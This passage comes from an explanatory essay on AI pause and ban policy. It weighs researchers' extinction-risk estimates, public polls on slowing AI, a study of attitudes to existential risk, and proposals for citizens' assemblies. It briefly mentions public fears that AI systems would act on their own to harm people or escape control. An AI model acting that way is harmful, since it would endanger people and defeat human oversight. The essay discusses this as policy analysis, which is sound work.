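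Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments should choose policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This test works well for precautions with few drawbacks, but a long, broad ban fails it because the ban would achieve little if there were no danger. However, the test is one-sided and puts the burden of proof on people who want to stop, because it covers whether a ban would be worthwhile if the risk were tiny but not whether continuing would be worthwhile if the risk were large.

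Governments may not need a precise estimate of the extinction risk. If a broad ban is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.21 per cent, as in the invented example earlier, a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent and a researcher who puts it at 5 per cent can support the same ban. They would disagree if the ban did so much harm that the threshold rose to 2 per cent. Better estimates of the harm a ban would do might therefore settle more arguments than better estimates of the extinction risk.

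Newspapers usually report the researchers' median of 5 per cent, which fairly describes the typical view. But a government that weighted every researcher's answer equally would use the mean, because expected harm depends on the average probability. The mean is more than three times as high, largely because a minority gave very high answers, with about one researcher in 20 saying 70 per cent or more.

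Irving says he is "not claiming precision" with his figure. He uses it to express how many basic questions about AI remain unsettled, and he concludes that the time to pause is now. Such uncertainty would normally favour a temporary ban, but Irving expects some disagreements to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, a ban that ended only when scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe might never end, because the evidence they needed would come from building it.

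None of these surveys measures how much of the risk a particular ban would remove, so even a reliable estimate of the danger would not be enough to decide how broad or long a ban should be.

### Polls on slowing, pausing and banning AI

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This result can't be compared with the researchers' 5 per cent, because "somewhat likely" could mean almost any probability.

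Support for slowing down is also widespread. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Opponents of a pause expect fears of this kind to prolong it.

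Other polls come closer to asking about a halt, but they tend to combine different kinds:

- In September 2026, 68 per cent of American voters supported Sanders and Casar's bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). One figure for the whole bill cannot show whether people liked its temporary pause, its permanent ban or both. The poll also appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled their plan.
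- In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first answer is a conditional ban and the second a permanent one.
- More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development (Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Amodei wants to slow development and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, so both would belong to this majority.

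CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This seems to conflict with the 68 per cent support for a bill to temporarily stop advanced development, possibly because people often approve of a single proposal when a pollster describes it but choose something milder from a list of options.

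Together, the polls suggest that fear of extinction does not lead most people to demand the most severe ban. But they come from different samples, so they can't show whether the people who fear extinction are the ones who would settle for a slowdown. To find out, a pollster could tell randomly chosen groups that the chance of extinction was 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, then ask each group to choose between no halt, a one-year pause, a ban until scientists agreed that AI was safe, and a permanent ban. None of the results above comes from such an experiment.

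One experiment did vary how people thought about the size of the harm. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British participants to compare three outcomes adapted from Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference between the second and third outcomes is greater than the difference between the first and second. Among participants told to assume that humanity would otherwise have a very long future much better than the present, about three-quarters agreed with him. People's views about extinction therefore depend partly on whether they have considered what would be lost, and short poll questions rarely prompt them to consider it.

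### Who should set the acceptable risk

The polls described here also did not ask people what risk of extinction they would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a drug, although plane passengers at least choose to fly. Compton's reported limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb was one physicist's private judgement. An experiment could establish what risk most people would accept, but the majority might be mistaken about the danger or too willing to impose it on others, including people in other countries and future generations. Surveys can show whether a halt would have public support, but not whether it would be justified.

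Experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable either. An AI researcher may know more than most people about how likely a system is to escape control, but not about how much risk people should take in exchange for new medicines. AI companies now largely decide this for themselves, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October 2026.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by the political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), proposes a citizens' assembly instead. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies usually hear from experts and discuss the evidence before they decide, so their conclusions should be better informed than poll answers. Cremer and Kemp wanted assemblies to consider emergency measures partly to prevent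 governments from abusing those measures. Landemore and Tang also want an assembly to help rivals trust each other.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can be sure of catching a hare, a smaller meal, alone. Every hunter would prefer to share the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will leave first. They argue that companies and countries would likewise be better off developing AI slowly together, but each races because it expects the others to race. Companies and countries therefore need a way to check what their rivals are doing and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could do some of the checking, but they would not reassure a foreign government if the companies hired them and chose the risk limits they apply.

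The comparison holds only if everyone involved thinks racing is dangerous. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent would rather slow down along with its rivals than win, because winning could kill its own people too. A government that considers the risk negligible may prefer to win even when it trusts its rivals to slow down. An assembly's assurances would not change that preference, because the government would first have to accept a higher estimate of the risk.

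An assembly could decide that a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction was too high, but it would need experts to judge whether a particular system exceeded that limit, and they might disagree as widely as the researchers in the surveys do. The assembly could also choose who bears the burden of proof when the experts disagree. That choice might affect the length of a ban more than the limit does, because a ban would end much sooner if its supporters had to prove danger than if developers had to prove safety. The United States and China would still have to follow the assembly's decision, and neither has agreed to let an assembly set the pace of AI.
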